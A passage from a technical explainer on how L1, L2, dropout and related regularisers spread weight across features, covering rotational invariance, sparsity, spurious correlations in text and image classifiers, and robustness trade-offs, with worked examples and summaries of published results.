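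A smaller example does compare the methods directly, using eight clinical measurements from 67 prostate cancer patients for training and 30 for testing. The test error was 0.57 for ridge, 0.50 for the lasso and 0.38 for the elastic net. The standard errors were between 0.11 and 0.19, so this ranking is uncertain too. Cross-validation chose λ₂ = 1,000 here, which is so large that the correlations had no effect on the elastic net's fit.

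### Rotating the inputs

Design 4 had 25 useless inputs. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied what happens when useless inputs far outnumber training examples. The argument against L2 starts from rotational invariance. If each example is a point with one coordinate per input, a rotation turns all the points about the origin without changing any distances or angles. A learning algorithm is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training examples and the test example in the same way never changes the prediction. After a rotation, each coordinate is a mixture of the original inputs, so a rotationally invariant algorithm cannot favour single inputs over mixtures of them.

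L2-penalised logistic regression is rotationally invariant. If M is a rotation, then

(Mw)·(Mx) = w·x and ‖Mw‖ = ‖w‖

Rotated weights on rotated data thus give the same scores, logistic loss and L2 penalty as the original weights on the original data. If w minimises the penalised loss before the rotation, Mw minimises it afterwards, and the predictions are the same. The L1 penalty, however, can change under rotation. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. In the two-input example, the same rotation turned x₁ and x₂ into their shared and difference directions. Working out the ridge weights in those directions was valid only because the rotation leaves the ridge penalty unchanged.

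Ng's list of rotationally invariant methods also includes logistic regression without a penalty, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and neural networks trained by gradient descent from random Gaussian weights. It does not include naive Bayes or decision trees that split on one input at a time. Strictly speaking, standardising the inputs before fitting breaks the invariance, because a rotation changes the variances of the individual inputs.

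### Why one relevant input can need so many examples

Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a problem with p inputs in which the label depends only on whether a single input exceeds a threshold. To reach an error rate of ε on that problem, the algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to p/ε.

The proof starts from a standard result in learning theory that, for any algorithm, there is a linear classifier on p inputs and a distribution of those inputs that require on the order of p/ε examples. This classifier may depend on every input, but a rotation can always align its weight vector with the first axis, so that only the first input matters. A rotationally invariant algorithm makes the same predictions in the original and rotated problems, so it needs just as many examples even when only one input matters.

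Ng proved that the number of examples L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows at most in proportion to log p times a polynomial in quantities such as the number of relevant inputs, the size of their weights and 1/ε. The proof bounds the number of meaningfully different classifiers whose weights satisfy a given limit on the L1 norm.

Chance correlations give a rougher explanation of both results. With n examples, an irrelevant input typically has a sample correlation of about 1/√n with the label, and the largest among p such inputs is about √(2 log p / n). The L1 penalty only has to be strong enough to exclude the input with the largest correlation, which is about 0.37 with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs. With a million inputs, the largest correlation rises to 0.53, and doubling the number of examples brings it back to 0.37. An L2 penalty leaves some weight on every irrelevant input, so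 the damage depends on the sum of their squared chance correlations, which is about p/n. To keep that sum constant, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

Ng's experiment used 100 examples, 30 of them for choosing the penalty strength, and up to 1,000 inputs, of which one was relevant. Results were averaged over at least 100 repetitions. The error rate stayed low with L1 even at 1,000 inputs, but with L2 it rose quickly towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. This agrees with a calculation for a very strong L2 penalty, which makes each weight proportional to its input's covariance with the label. For independent inputs, the calculated error rate is about 31% at 100 inputs and 43% at 1,000. L1 also did better when three inputs were relevant, and when every input was relevant but each had half the weight of the one before. The pattern was the same with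 200 examples.

The result seems to conflict with how well max-margin classifiers have performed on data with very many inputs. Ng points out that performance depends on the ratio of the margin to the overall spread of the data, and that adding irrelevant inputs increases the spread without reducing the margin.

### More examples than inputs

Earlier lower bounds for a fixed problem with one relevant input lapse once there are as many examples as inputs. Without noise, least squares then finds the relevant input exactly. Noise restores the disadvantage, as Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues found in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024). In their regression problem, the outcome is the first of p uncorrelated inputs plus noise of variance σ², each input has a variance of 1, and there are m examples per input. For every rotationally invariant algorithm,

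excess error ≥ ((p − 1)/p) · σ²/(σ² + m)

With σ² = 1 and ten examples per input, this error is about 9% of the signal's variance, whether there are a hundred inputs or ten thousand. Methods that favour sparse weights can reach an error of order σ² log p / n, where n = mp is the total number of examples.

The proof also shows that ridge with the right λ is almost exactly the best possible method for a problem whose true weights point in a random direction. Its excess error is σ²/(σ² + m), and no method can improve on it by more than one part in p. A rotationally invariant algorithm does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it can't do better on any of them than the best method does when the direction is random. Ridge does poorly with a single relevant input in exchange for doing nearly as well as possible on average over all directions.

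Changing how the weights are parameterised can also break the symmetry, without an L1 penalty. Warmuth and colleagues replace each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and run gradient descent on the two factors, which they call a spindly network. Each weight then changes at a speed proportional to its own size, so weights that start to grow speed up, while the rest stay near zero for a long time. The advantage depends on stopping early, because with enough training the weights reach the same least-squares solution as ordinary gradient descent.

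They also tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. An ordinary network and one with a spindly input layer both reached 85% accuracy. When they doubled the number of inputs by adding pixels of pure noise, the spindly network stayed at 85%. The ordinary one fell to 71%, and its weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as those on the picture. They then added the correct label as ten further inputs. The spindly network reached 100% and made almost no use of the picture, while the ordinary network reached 98% and relied less on the label inputs.

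The same gap appears in classification even without added noise. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied logistic regression in which only s of the p inputs matter and each label is sampled according to its true probability. If the training data gave the true probabilities instead of sampled labels, rotationally invariant methods would recover the weights exactly once the number of examples, n, exceeded p. With sampled labels, their expected logistic loss exceeds the minimum by at least on the order of (p − 1)/n, whereas the best achievable rate for sparse problems is about s log p / n.

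Ghosh and colleagues show that a spindly model approaches this rate, although their bound includes a small fixed term that does not shrink with more data. Their lower bound assumes independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance. The gap persisted in their experiments with unequal variances, but no proof covers that case yet.

### Dense signals and the bet on sparsity

Ng's lower bound is a worst-case result showing that a hard problem exists for each algorithm, and the proof constructs that problem by rotating a distribution that was already hard. A rotationally invariant algorithm can't favour single inputs, but it can favour the directions in which the data vary most. Ridge does, and Hastie's formula for its bias shows that it shrinks the true weights least along the largest principal components. If the outcome depends mainly on those components, ridge can learn it from few examples however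 many inputs there are. Design 3 is such a case, with forty inputs but only one direction that matters much.

The lower bounds also concern problems with few relevant inputs. Tibshirani's simulations gave a more balanced comparison of how well each method predicts. With a few large effects, the lasso does well and ridge does poorly. With a small to moderate number of medium-sized effects, the lasso is best and ridge comes second. With many small effects, ridge is best by a good margin.

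An analyst who doesn't know which of these situations applies might still choose L1. Tibshirani, quoted in Gelman (2013), gives the argument for this, which he says Hastie and colleagues named the "bet on sparsity". L1 methods estimate the true weights efficiently if they are sparse, meaning that most are zero. If they are dense, no method can recover them without a large amount of data for each weight, so choosing L1 loses little.

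Gelman asks what the principle can mean in social science, where no effect is exactly zero. The simulations suggest another difficulty. The second half of the argument is about recovering the true weights, but a model can predict well without recovering them. In design 3, ridge gave weight to all forty inputs, so it did not identify the twenty that mattered, but its error was 39% lower than the lasso's. Predictions can therefore be much worse if the bet on sparsity is wrong, especially when the inputs are correlated.

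In economics, the evidence favours dense models over sparse ones. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, fitted data from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance with a Bayesian model that could both drop predictors and shrink the weights of those it kept. The data usually supported a wide range of models, many of them with a large number of predictors, rather than a single sparse model. Overlap between predictors could explain part of this, since near-copies can replace each other in a model without changing its fit. But the Bayesian model also estimated what share of the predictors was useful. According to the researchers' summary on Liberty Street Economics, also titled *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, only one of the six data sets clearly favoured a very small share. In two others, one macroeconomic and one financial, the preferred model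 used every predictor.

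## Text classifiers whose strongest words disappear or mislead

In the gene data and simulations, the training and test data came from the same source, but text changes more. Spammers drop words that filters already catch, news topics come and go, and two reviewers who dislike the same film may express that in different words. A simple text classifier has one feature for each word in its vocabulary, usually 1 if the word appears in the text and 0 if it doesn't. Spreading weight over many words protects such a classifier when one of them is missing, but it also gives weight to words that merely tend to accompany an opinion, such as the name of a film genre.

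### Weight undertraining

When a few features predict the label very well, training can leave many weaker features with weights that are too small, even if the weaker ones are just as informative together. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, call this weight undertraining. Their first example is a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. The network drove well in one direction but swerved in the other. It had relied mostly on a ditch beside the road and had learned little from the road's faint edges. The ditch was always on the right in training, but it was on the left on the way back.

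Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data. Ten independent features, each with variance 1, contribute equally to the probability of the label. An eleventh feature equals α times the sum of the ten, plus a little noise, so when α is large it carries nearly all the information by itself. They trained a regularised logistic regression on 1,000 examples and then removed the eleventh feature from the test data. The removal made no difference when α was small, but accuracy fell sharply when α was large, even though the ten weak features still contained everything needed to predict the label.

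An L2 penalty doesn't prevent this, because it spreads weight according to the scale of the features. If we ignore the noise, the weights with the smallest L2 norm that produce a given score leave the ten weak features with a fraction 1/(1 + 10α²) of the total effect. This fraction is 9% at α = 1 and 0.1% at α = 10, where the strong feature's values are about 32 times as large as those of a weak one. If all eleven features were standardised, the weak ones would together keep half of the effect.

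Small weights aren't harmful in themselves here. If all ten shrank by the same factor, every score would still have the correct sign after the strong feature was removed. But each weight also contains sampling error, which doesn't shrink in proportion. Once the error is larger than the useful part, the remaining weights point in a nearly random direction.

Sutton and colleagues propose feature bagging as a remedy. They divide the features into overlapping sets, or bags, to separate strong features from the weaker ones they would swamp. They train a model on each bag and then combine the models. Their main version multiplies the models' probabilities, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. For the models they used, this is equivalent to a single model whose weights are the weighted average of the separate models' weights. Ordinary training on all the features could in principle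 have produced the same weights. In the synthetic example, with the strong feature in one bag and the ten weak ones in the other, an equal average would leave the weak features with about half of the effect at any large α.

Sutton and colleagues tested the method on conditional random fields, which extend logistic regression to label every word of a sentence while taking neighbouring labels into account. One task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in Reuters news. One bag contained fragments of words and the other contained membership of lists of known names. Both also included basic features such as the word itself. They measured F1, which combines the share of labelled names that are right with the share of actual names found. F1 rose from 85.45 for a single model with all the features to 86.61 with bagging. On a second task, finding noun phrases in the Wall Street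 Journal, it rose from 94.34 to 94.77. Word lists had not improved the single model on this task and helped only with bagging.

All of these models had a Gaussian prior on the weights, which is an L2 penalty, but its variance of 10 made the penalty weak. Sutton and colleagues give results for that strength only, so a stronger penalty might have closed some of the gap. They also argue that bagging did not work by reducing overfitting, because every model, bagged or not, scored 99.9 on its training data. That argument is not very convincing, since models that fit the training data equally well can still differ in how much they overfit. Nobody removed features from the news test sets, so only the synthetic experiment bears directly on missing words.

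### Planning for the worst deletion

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) presents a classifier designed for missing features. For example, a word like "hurricane" might identify spam very well for a few weeks and then vanish from the mail. Globerson and Roweis describe regularisation that spreads weight more evenly as the common way to avoid relying on any single feature, but they object that it is too generic because it ignores which deletions would do the most damage in a given task.

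They treat training as a game. One player chooses the weights, and an adversary then deletes up to K features from each training example, setting them to zero. For an example with signed score m, feature j contributes y·wⱼxⱼ to that score, so the most damaging choice is to delete the K largest contributions. The method, called FDROP, minimises

½(w₁² + … + wₚ²) + C × the sum of max(0, 1 − m′) over the training examples

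where m′ is the signed score after the worst deletion. With m in place of m′, this is the standard support vector machine. FDROP therefore keeps the L2 penalty and changes only the loss.

Suppose one set of weights gives an example contributions of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives it four contributions of 0.55. Both scores are 2.2, and an ordinary support vector machine has zero loss on either. With K = 1, FDROP removes the largest contribution, so the first score falls to 0.2 and its loss rises to 0.8, while the second falls only to 1.65 and its loss stays at zero. FDROP thus spreads weight over the features present in each example. The L2 penalty can't do this because it depends only on the weights. However, FDROP requires solving a much larger optimisation problem, which Globerson and Roweis considered practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

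In a synthetic test with 20 features, the support vector machine's error rose steadily as the most informative feature became more likely to be deleted from the test data, while FDROP's error stayed roughly constant. Both methods were then trained on 50 images of each of two handwritten digits. When up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted at random from the test images, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's.

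For spam, Globerson and Roweis used a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features and a personal collection of 5,000 emails with 185 terms, again with 50 training examples. On the public collection, FDROP was better even when they deleted no features. On the personal collection, it was better up to about 20 deletions, after which neither method did better than always guessing the more common class.

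These comparisons are fair to the L2 penalty in one respect, because both methods were tuned on held-out examples with the same deletions as the test set. But the training sets were small, which favours any method that guards against overfitting and may explain the gain on intact emails. The tests also deleted features at random, while FDROP is designed for deletions chosen by an adversary. In the digit experiments, the best K was well below the number of pixels removed.

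### Dropout as a penalty with a different strength for each word

Assuming that an adversary deletes the words is often too pessimistic. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, point out that a document may lack some words typical of its topic because its author chose synonyms. They therefore minimise the average loss over random deletions instead of the worst-case loss.

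Random deletion during training is called dropout. Each time the algorithm uses an example, it sets each feature to zero with probability δ and divides the rest by 1 − δ, which keeps the average input the same. For squared loss and standardised inputs, this amounts to ridge regression, as in the two-thermometer example. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out dropout's effect on logistic regression.

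Deletion makes each example's score vary around its usual value. Logistic loss curves upwards, so this variation raises the average loss by about half the curvature times the variance of the score. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of class +1, and the variance is δ/(1 − δ) times the sum of xⱼ²wⱼ² over the features. Adding up over the training examples, which i numbers, gives

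extra loss from dropout ≈ λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + … + λₚwₚ²

λⱼ = ½ · δ/(1 − δ) · the sum over examples of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ²

This is an L2 penalty with a separate strength λⱼ for each feature, whereas plain ridge uses the same λ for all of them. Only texts that contain a word add to its λⱼ, and texts that the model classifies confidently add little.

With 1,000 reviews and δ = 0.5, a word that appears in 800 reviews, with predictions near 50%, has a λⱼ of 100. A word that appears in 20 reviews, all classified with 95% confidence, has a λⱼ of about 0.5. Dropout therefore allows a rare but predictive word to have a large weight. Ridge penalises both words equally, although the rare word's weight affects only 20 of the reviews.

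Wager and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. They scaled all the features alike, so standardisation could not explain the result. With 75 training examples and the best settings for each method, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that contained a useful feature, against 66% for L2. Over all test examples the figures were lower, at 55% and 53%, because four-fifths contained no signal.

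Dropout was more accurate than L2-penalised logistic regression on all six text-classification tasks tested, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. On a large set of IMDb film reviews, it raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.7%. Dropout's extra loss doesn't depend on the labels, so Wager and colleagues could also estimate it from unlabelled reviews, which raised accuracy to 89.2%. The test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so these gains are in ordinary prediction and don't measure resistance to a shift.

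The formula is an approximation that fails for large weights. Suppose a classifier uses a single word. When dropout deletes that word, the score is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, however large the weight. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, prove that the exact penalty on a single non-zero weight therefore never exceeds 0.69δ, while an L2 penalty grows without limit. A classifier trained with dropout can rely on one excellent feature more readily than a classifier trained with L2 can. But when two features push the score in the same direction, raising the smaller weight from zero can reduce the dropout penalty, which encourages the classifier to spread weight across both.

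Dropout doesn't always spread weight more than L2 does. In one of Helmbold and Long's constructed problems, one feature is right 90% of the time, and on every example slightly more than half of the others are right, so a majority vote of the others is always correct. Logistic regression with a weak L2 penalty classifies every example correctly. Dropout with δ = 0.5 gives the first feature too much weight and gets at least 10% of examples wrong when there are more than 125 features. Helmbold and Long also construct an opposite case, in which one small-valued feature needs a very large weight. Dropout makes no errors on that problem, while L2 misclassifies at least one example in seven unless the penalty is very weak.

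### Reviews edited to reverse their meaning

All of these methods rely on the words left in a text still pointing to the right label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) created texts in which many of the words don't. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDb reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene from "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Plot summaries, actors and genres mostly stayed the same.

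A support vector machine trained on 1,707 of the original reviews classified 80.0% of original test reviews correctly, but only 51.0% of the edited ones. "Romantic" was among its strongest signs of a positive review and "horror" among its strongest signs of a negative one. The workers rarely changed such words, since doing so would not change the verdict. Kaushik and colleagues also trained the classifier on reviews with every edited passage removed. It still reached 57.8% accuracy on intact reviews, so the remaining words carry some information about the label.

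Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tested whether the strength of the L2 penalty affects how well classifiers handle edited reviews. They trained logistic regression on three sets of original texts: full IMDb reviews, single sentences from those reviews, and sentences from Amazon reviews of Kindle books. For the Kindle test, they edited 500 sentences themselves. They used scikit-learn, a Python library, which sets the penalty through a number C. According to its *LogisticRegression* documentation, C is the inverse of the regularisation strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

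| Test texts | C = 0.01 (strongest penalty) | C = 0.1 | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 (weakest penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews, original | .795 | .811 | .816 | .809 | .797 |
| IMDb reviews, edited | .578 | .605 | .615 | .617 | .611 |
| IMDb sentences, original | .689 | .722 | .711 | .668 | .643 |
| IMDb sentences, edited | .554 | .595 | .605 | .598 | .573 |
| Kindle, original | .826 | .884 | .888 | .856 | .846 |
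| Kindle, edited | .408 | .452 | .514 | .534 | .520 |

Wang and Culotta conclude that choosing the penalty carefully brings only minor improvements, within 0.02. They explain that many spurious words correlate so strongly with the label that regularisation can't reduce their influence enough. Their conclusion is right when compared with the default of C = 1. The best setting adds 0.002 on full reviews, nothing on IMDb sentences and 0.02 on Kindle, and the Kindle gain is about one standard error for 500 test sentences.

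The choice of C matters more over the whole range. On Kindle, accuracy on edited sentences falls from .534 at C = 10 to .408 at C = 0.01, where the classifier gives 59% of them the label they had before editing. General underfitting explains only part of this, because between C = 1 and C = 0.01 accuracy falls by 6 points on the original Kindle sentences and by 11 on the edited ones. The strongest penalty also gives the lowest accuracy on edited texts in both IMDb sets, though the differences there are smaller. The weakest penalty isn't the best in any of the three sets.

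One likely reason is that a very strong penalty makes each weight nearly proportional to the word's covariance with the label, as in the example of the near-copies, and this favours common words. Suppose half of all reviews are negative, "boring" appears in 2% of reviews and 90% of those are negative. Its covariance with the label is 0.02 × (−0.8) = −0.016. If "movie" appears in 60% of reviews and 52% of those are negative, its covariance is 0.6 × (−0.04) = −0.024. Under a strong enough penalty, "movie" would get the larger negative weight, though it barely helps predict whether a review is negative.

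### Deleting a word and reversing it

Spreading weight across words can help when words are deleted and hurt when reviews are edited, because the two changes affect the rest of the text differently. Suppose a positive review contains one word that states the opinion and nine that only tend to accompany positive opinions. One classifier puts most of its weight on the opinion word, and another spreads its weight across all ten. In both classifiers, the opposite opinion word has the opposite weight.

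| Contributions to the score | Original review | Opinion word deleted | Opinion word reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: 2.0 and nine of 0.05 | 2.45 | 0.45 | −1.55 |
| Spread: 0.6 and nine of 0.2 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 1.20 |

After the deletion, the review is still positive. Both classifiers get it right, but the spread classifier has a much wider margin. After the reversal, the review is negative, and only the concentrated classifier gets it right. In the spread classifier, the nine background words contribute the same amount in both cases. This makes up for the deleted word, but it also outweighs the word that makes the reversed review negative.

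The edited reviews are a severe test because each keeps its background words but has the opposite label. Background words that favoured the right label in training now favour the wrong one throughout the test set, so all of these weak features fail together. Ordinary changes in text rarely make so many features fail at once. A classifier used only on typical film reviews gains accuracy from the tendency of horror films to get worse reviews.

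Changing the training data helped far more than changing the penalty. Wang and Culotta generated extra examples automatically by replacing words such as "boring" with their antonyms and reversing the label. At the default penalty, accuracy on edited texts rose from .615 to .744 for full IMDb reviews, from .605 to .660 for IMDb sentences and from .514 to .624 for Kindle. Accuracy on the original texts fell by between 2 and 7 points. For example, the negative weight on "free", which is common in complaints about free Kindle books, shrank from −1.41 to −0.92, while the negative weight on "terrible" grew from −1.28 to −2.34.

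Kaushik and colleagues also tested their classifiers on text from other sites, where the background words differ but their association with the labels isn't systematically reversed. They compared a support vector machine trained on a mix of 3,400 original and edited IMDb reviews with one trained on 3,400 originals alone. Training on the mix raised accuracy from 81.8% to 87.6% on Yelp reviews, from 61.2% to 66.5% on Twitter posts and from 74.7% to 77.1% on Amazon reviews.

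## One strong feature against a hundred weak ones

In the film-review example, nine background words outweighed one opinion word because all nine pointed the wrong way at once. A cleaner version has a core input equal to the label y, which is +1 or −1, and 100 spurious inputs that each equal 0.2y. Every training example then puts the same condition on the weights:

w₀ + 0.2(w₁ + … + w₁₀₀) ≥ 1

where w₀ is the weight on the core input. The max-margin classifier meets this condition with the smallest sum of squares, which makes each weight proportional to the size of its input. The core input gets 0.2 and each weak input gets 0.04. The core input then contributes 0.2 to the score, and the weak inputs contribute 100 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the classifier draws 80% of its score from inputs that are individually five times smaller. Its sum of squares is 0.2, compared with 1 for a classifier that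 uses the core input alone.

The classifier with the smallest L1 norm instead puts a weight of 1 on the core input and 0 on the weak ones, because a unit of score requires an absolute weight of 1 on the core input but a total of 5 across the weak ones.

The strength of the L2 penalty does not change the 20:80 split. All the training examples lie on one line through the origin, so ridge regression, L2-penalised logistic regression and gradient descent from zero weights all give weights in the same proportions. A stronger penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

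### When the inputs change

If all 100 weak inputs reverse after training, the max-margin score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and every prediction is wrong. If they drop to zero, the score is 0.2 and every prediction is right. If each flips independently with probability one half, their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.08. At least 63 of the 100 must then flip to outweigh the core input's 0.2 and make the prediction wrong, which happens for 0.6% of examples.

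If the strong input is instead spurious and the 100 weak ones are core, both classifiers keep the same weights, because the training data are unchanged. If the strong input then reverses, the L1 classifier is always wrong, while the max-margin classifier scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 and is always right.

| Change after training | Max-margin (L2) accuracy | Minimum-L1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weak inputs vanish | 100% | 100% |
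| Each weak input flips with probability ½ | 99.4% | 100% |
| Weak inputs flip in four blocks of 25, each with probability ½ | 69% | 100% |
| All weak inputs reverse | 0% | 100% |
| Strong input vanishes | 100% | 50% (guessing) |
| Strong input reverses | 100% | 0% |

With k weak inputs of size s, the max-margin classifier divides its score between the weak inputs and the strong one in the ratio ks² to 1. If the weak inputs all reverse together, it misclassifies the example once ks² exceeds 1, which takes 26 inputs of size 0.2. Having many spurious inputs protects the classifier only if they fail separately. One input of size 2, 25 inputs of size 0.4 and 100 inputs of size 0.2 all give a ratio of 4 to 1, so a joint reversal does the same damage in each case. If each input instead flips independently with probability 1/2, the error rates are 50%, 11% and 0.6%.

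Standardising the inputs here lowers accuracy under independent flips from 99.4% to 54%, because every input then equals y and the weak inputs supply 99% of the score. The L1 classifier also loses its advantage. It selected the core input earlier only because that input had the largest values, and after standardising, the L1 penalty no longer favours any input.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a noisier version of the result. Their core input equals y, and each of D spurious inputs is ±1 and matches y independently with probability above (1 + c)/2. Weights of 1/√D on the spurious inputs have a combined L2 norm of 1 and give an average signed score of at least c√D, while the random variation in the score stays at about 1 or less. The margin from the spurious inputs therefore grows as √D, while the margin from the core input stays at 1. Once D is large enough, the spurious weights have a combined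 norm at least c√D/2 times the core weight. With 400 spurious inputs that each match y 75% of the time, the combined norm is at least 5 times the core weight.

One experiment tested this by adding a second layer of pixels to images of handwritten digits. Each added pixel was 0 or 0.1 and matched the image's class 55% of the time in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. Even at the lower rate, a majority vote of the 784 added pixels is right more than 99% of the time. In the test images no added pixel matched the class, and a small neural network's accuracy fell to zero. This change was harsher than reversing the training pattern, which would have left 40% to 45% of the pixels matching. The misleading signal in the test was five to ten times as strong as the helpful signal in training.

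### Small changes everywhere or a large change in one place

The same example shows why neither penalty gives general protection. Moving every input by 0.24 is enough to overturn the max-margin prediction, whereas the L1 classifier withstands any such shift below 1. If only one input can change, overturning the max-margin prediction requires moving the strong input by 5, from 1 to −4, but moving it by 1 overturns the L1 prediction.

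According to *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), for any way of measuring a change to the inputs, the linear classifier that withstands the largest change is the one whose weights are smallest in a matching norm, called the dual norm. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) lists the pairs of norms. An L2 penalty on the weights protects against changes with a limited sum of squares, and an L1 penalty protects against changes that can move each input only a limited distance.

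In the example, the max-margin classifier is guaranteed to withstand any set of input changes whose squares add up to less than 5. For the L1 classifier, the limit is 1. Reversing all 100 weak inputs changes each by 0.4, so the squares add up to 16. That is outside the max-margin classifier's guarantee, and every one of those changes pushes it toward the wrong class.

### Weak inputs that are worth using

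In the 1-against-100 example, the weak inputs add no information because the core input already gives the label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a case in which the weak inputs do add information. The strong input equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak inputs is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

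When η = 0.3, each of the 100 weak inputs predicts the label correctly 62% of the time, but their average does so 99.9% of the time, much more often than the strong input. The best classifier under training conditions therefore has to rely on the weak inputs, whatever the penalty or the amount of data. They resemble the noisy thermometers in the earlier example, where averaging was right.

An adversary who may shift each input by 2η, here 0.6, can still make every weak input look as if it came from the other class. The average then gives the right class only 0.1% of the time. The shift is smaller than each input's standard deviation of 1, but it moves all 100 inputs in the same direction.

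Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time before the shift. The strong input is wrong on 5% of examples, so when the strong and weak inputs conflict, the classifier must follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. After the shift, the inputs also conflict in the 95% of examples where the strong input is right. These conflicts are indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the classifier still follows the weak inputs at least as often, and its accuracy is at most 19%. As accuracy before the shift approaches 100%, accuracy after it falls towards zero.

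They also show that if η is at least 4/√d, a support vector machine with weights of fixed L2 norm has accuracy above 99% before the shift and below 1% after it. Training on shifted examples instead gives a classifier that relies on the strong input and is right 95% of the time in both conditions, so becoming robust lowers ordinary accuracy by about five points. On real handwritten digits, a standard linear classifier likewise gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label. Restricting it to the better-correlated pixels made it more robust, and adding the others back raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

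This protection leaves the classifier vulnerable to a different kind of change. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) points out that on the same data, changing the strong input alone defeats a classifier that relies on it, while a classifier that sums the weak inputs withstands a total change that grows with √d. The paper proves that no classifier for this task can be robust to both kinds of change.

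### Easy tasks that classifiers still fail

These failures all involve many spurious inputs or an unreliable core input. A photograph that clearly shows an animal's shape against a background of either grass or sand has neither. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore asked whether a classifier would still use the background when the task was as easy as possible, and they set five conditions for an easy task.

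The core features must determine the label completely, and their distribution must be the same during and after training. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature must be independent of the core features, so that the background gives no information about an animal's exact shape. The spurious feature must be a single input with two values in training. The core and spurious features must use separate inputs.

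Each condition rules out one known cause of failure. To illustrate the last one, they added a line to one colour channel of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The line had no relation to the class, but the channel also contained a faint copy of the picture, so the network used the channel. When they made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might, accuracy fell by at least 27 points. Blanking out the faint copy before training removed the problem.

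The simplest task that meets all five conditions has four kinds of example: cows and camels, each on grass or on sand. The core input is y, and the spurious input is y most of the time and −y otherwise. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that any classifier with a core weight larger than the absolute value of its spurious weight gets all four kinds right. Training accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the classifier that ignores the background from the others. The max-margin rule selects that classifier, and a single cow on sand in the training data is enough for it to do so, as in the earlier toy example.

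Such an exception removes weight only from the inputs that are reversed in it. If the 1-against-100 training set gained an example with 50 of the weak inputs reversed, the max-margin classifier would give those 50 zero weight, but the other 50 would still supply two-thirds of the score.

### Geometric skew

The digit test described at the start also met the five conditions, but the max-margin classifier still relied on the spurious input because real examples differ in how hard they are to classify.

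Suppose the shape input is ±1 for animals in plain view but only ±0.2 for animals that are partly hidden, and the background input is ±1. In the training set, all the hidden animals stand on their usual background, and all the exceptions are in plain view. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 5 to give the hidden animals a signed score of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 25. The max-margin classifier puts 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background, so its sum is 3.2. It labels a hidden cow on sand as a camel, with a score of −0.33. Adding a hidden cow on sand to the training set would change the weights to 5 and 0. An exception therefore removes the spurious weight completely only if it is as hard to classify by shape as the hardest ordinary example.

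Nagarajan and colleagues found empirically that the L2 norm needed to classify a training set from its core features grew with the number of examples, both for digits and for CIFAR-10. They suggested that larger sets contain more rare and difficult examples. A small group of exceptions to the spurious correlation seldom contains such examples, so fitting it from core features takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole set. They call this difference a geometric skew. The lowest-norm solution therefore uses the spurious input for the majority and a modest amount of core weight for the exceptions.

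Let r be the norm needed for the exceptions divided by the norm needed for the whole training set, both using core features only. For a spurious input of ±1, their theorem says that, roughly,

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the spurious input ≤ 1/r − 1

At r = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious input lowers a signed score by twice that weight, so examples that scored near 1 are misclassified. At r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose in between, and Nagarajan and colleagues didn't intend them as precise estimates. In the example with hidden animals, r is 0.2, the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67.

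The theorem covers linear classifiers, but similar failures appeared in tests of deep image networks. In one CIFAR-10 test, each picture had coloured lines drawn on it, and the colours matched the class in half of the training images. Accuracy dropped by at least 10 points when the colours no longer matched. In another test, on pictures of cats and dogs, nearly all of the 18,000 training images were tinted blue and about 20 were tinted green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy on green test images was more than 20 points lower.

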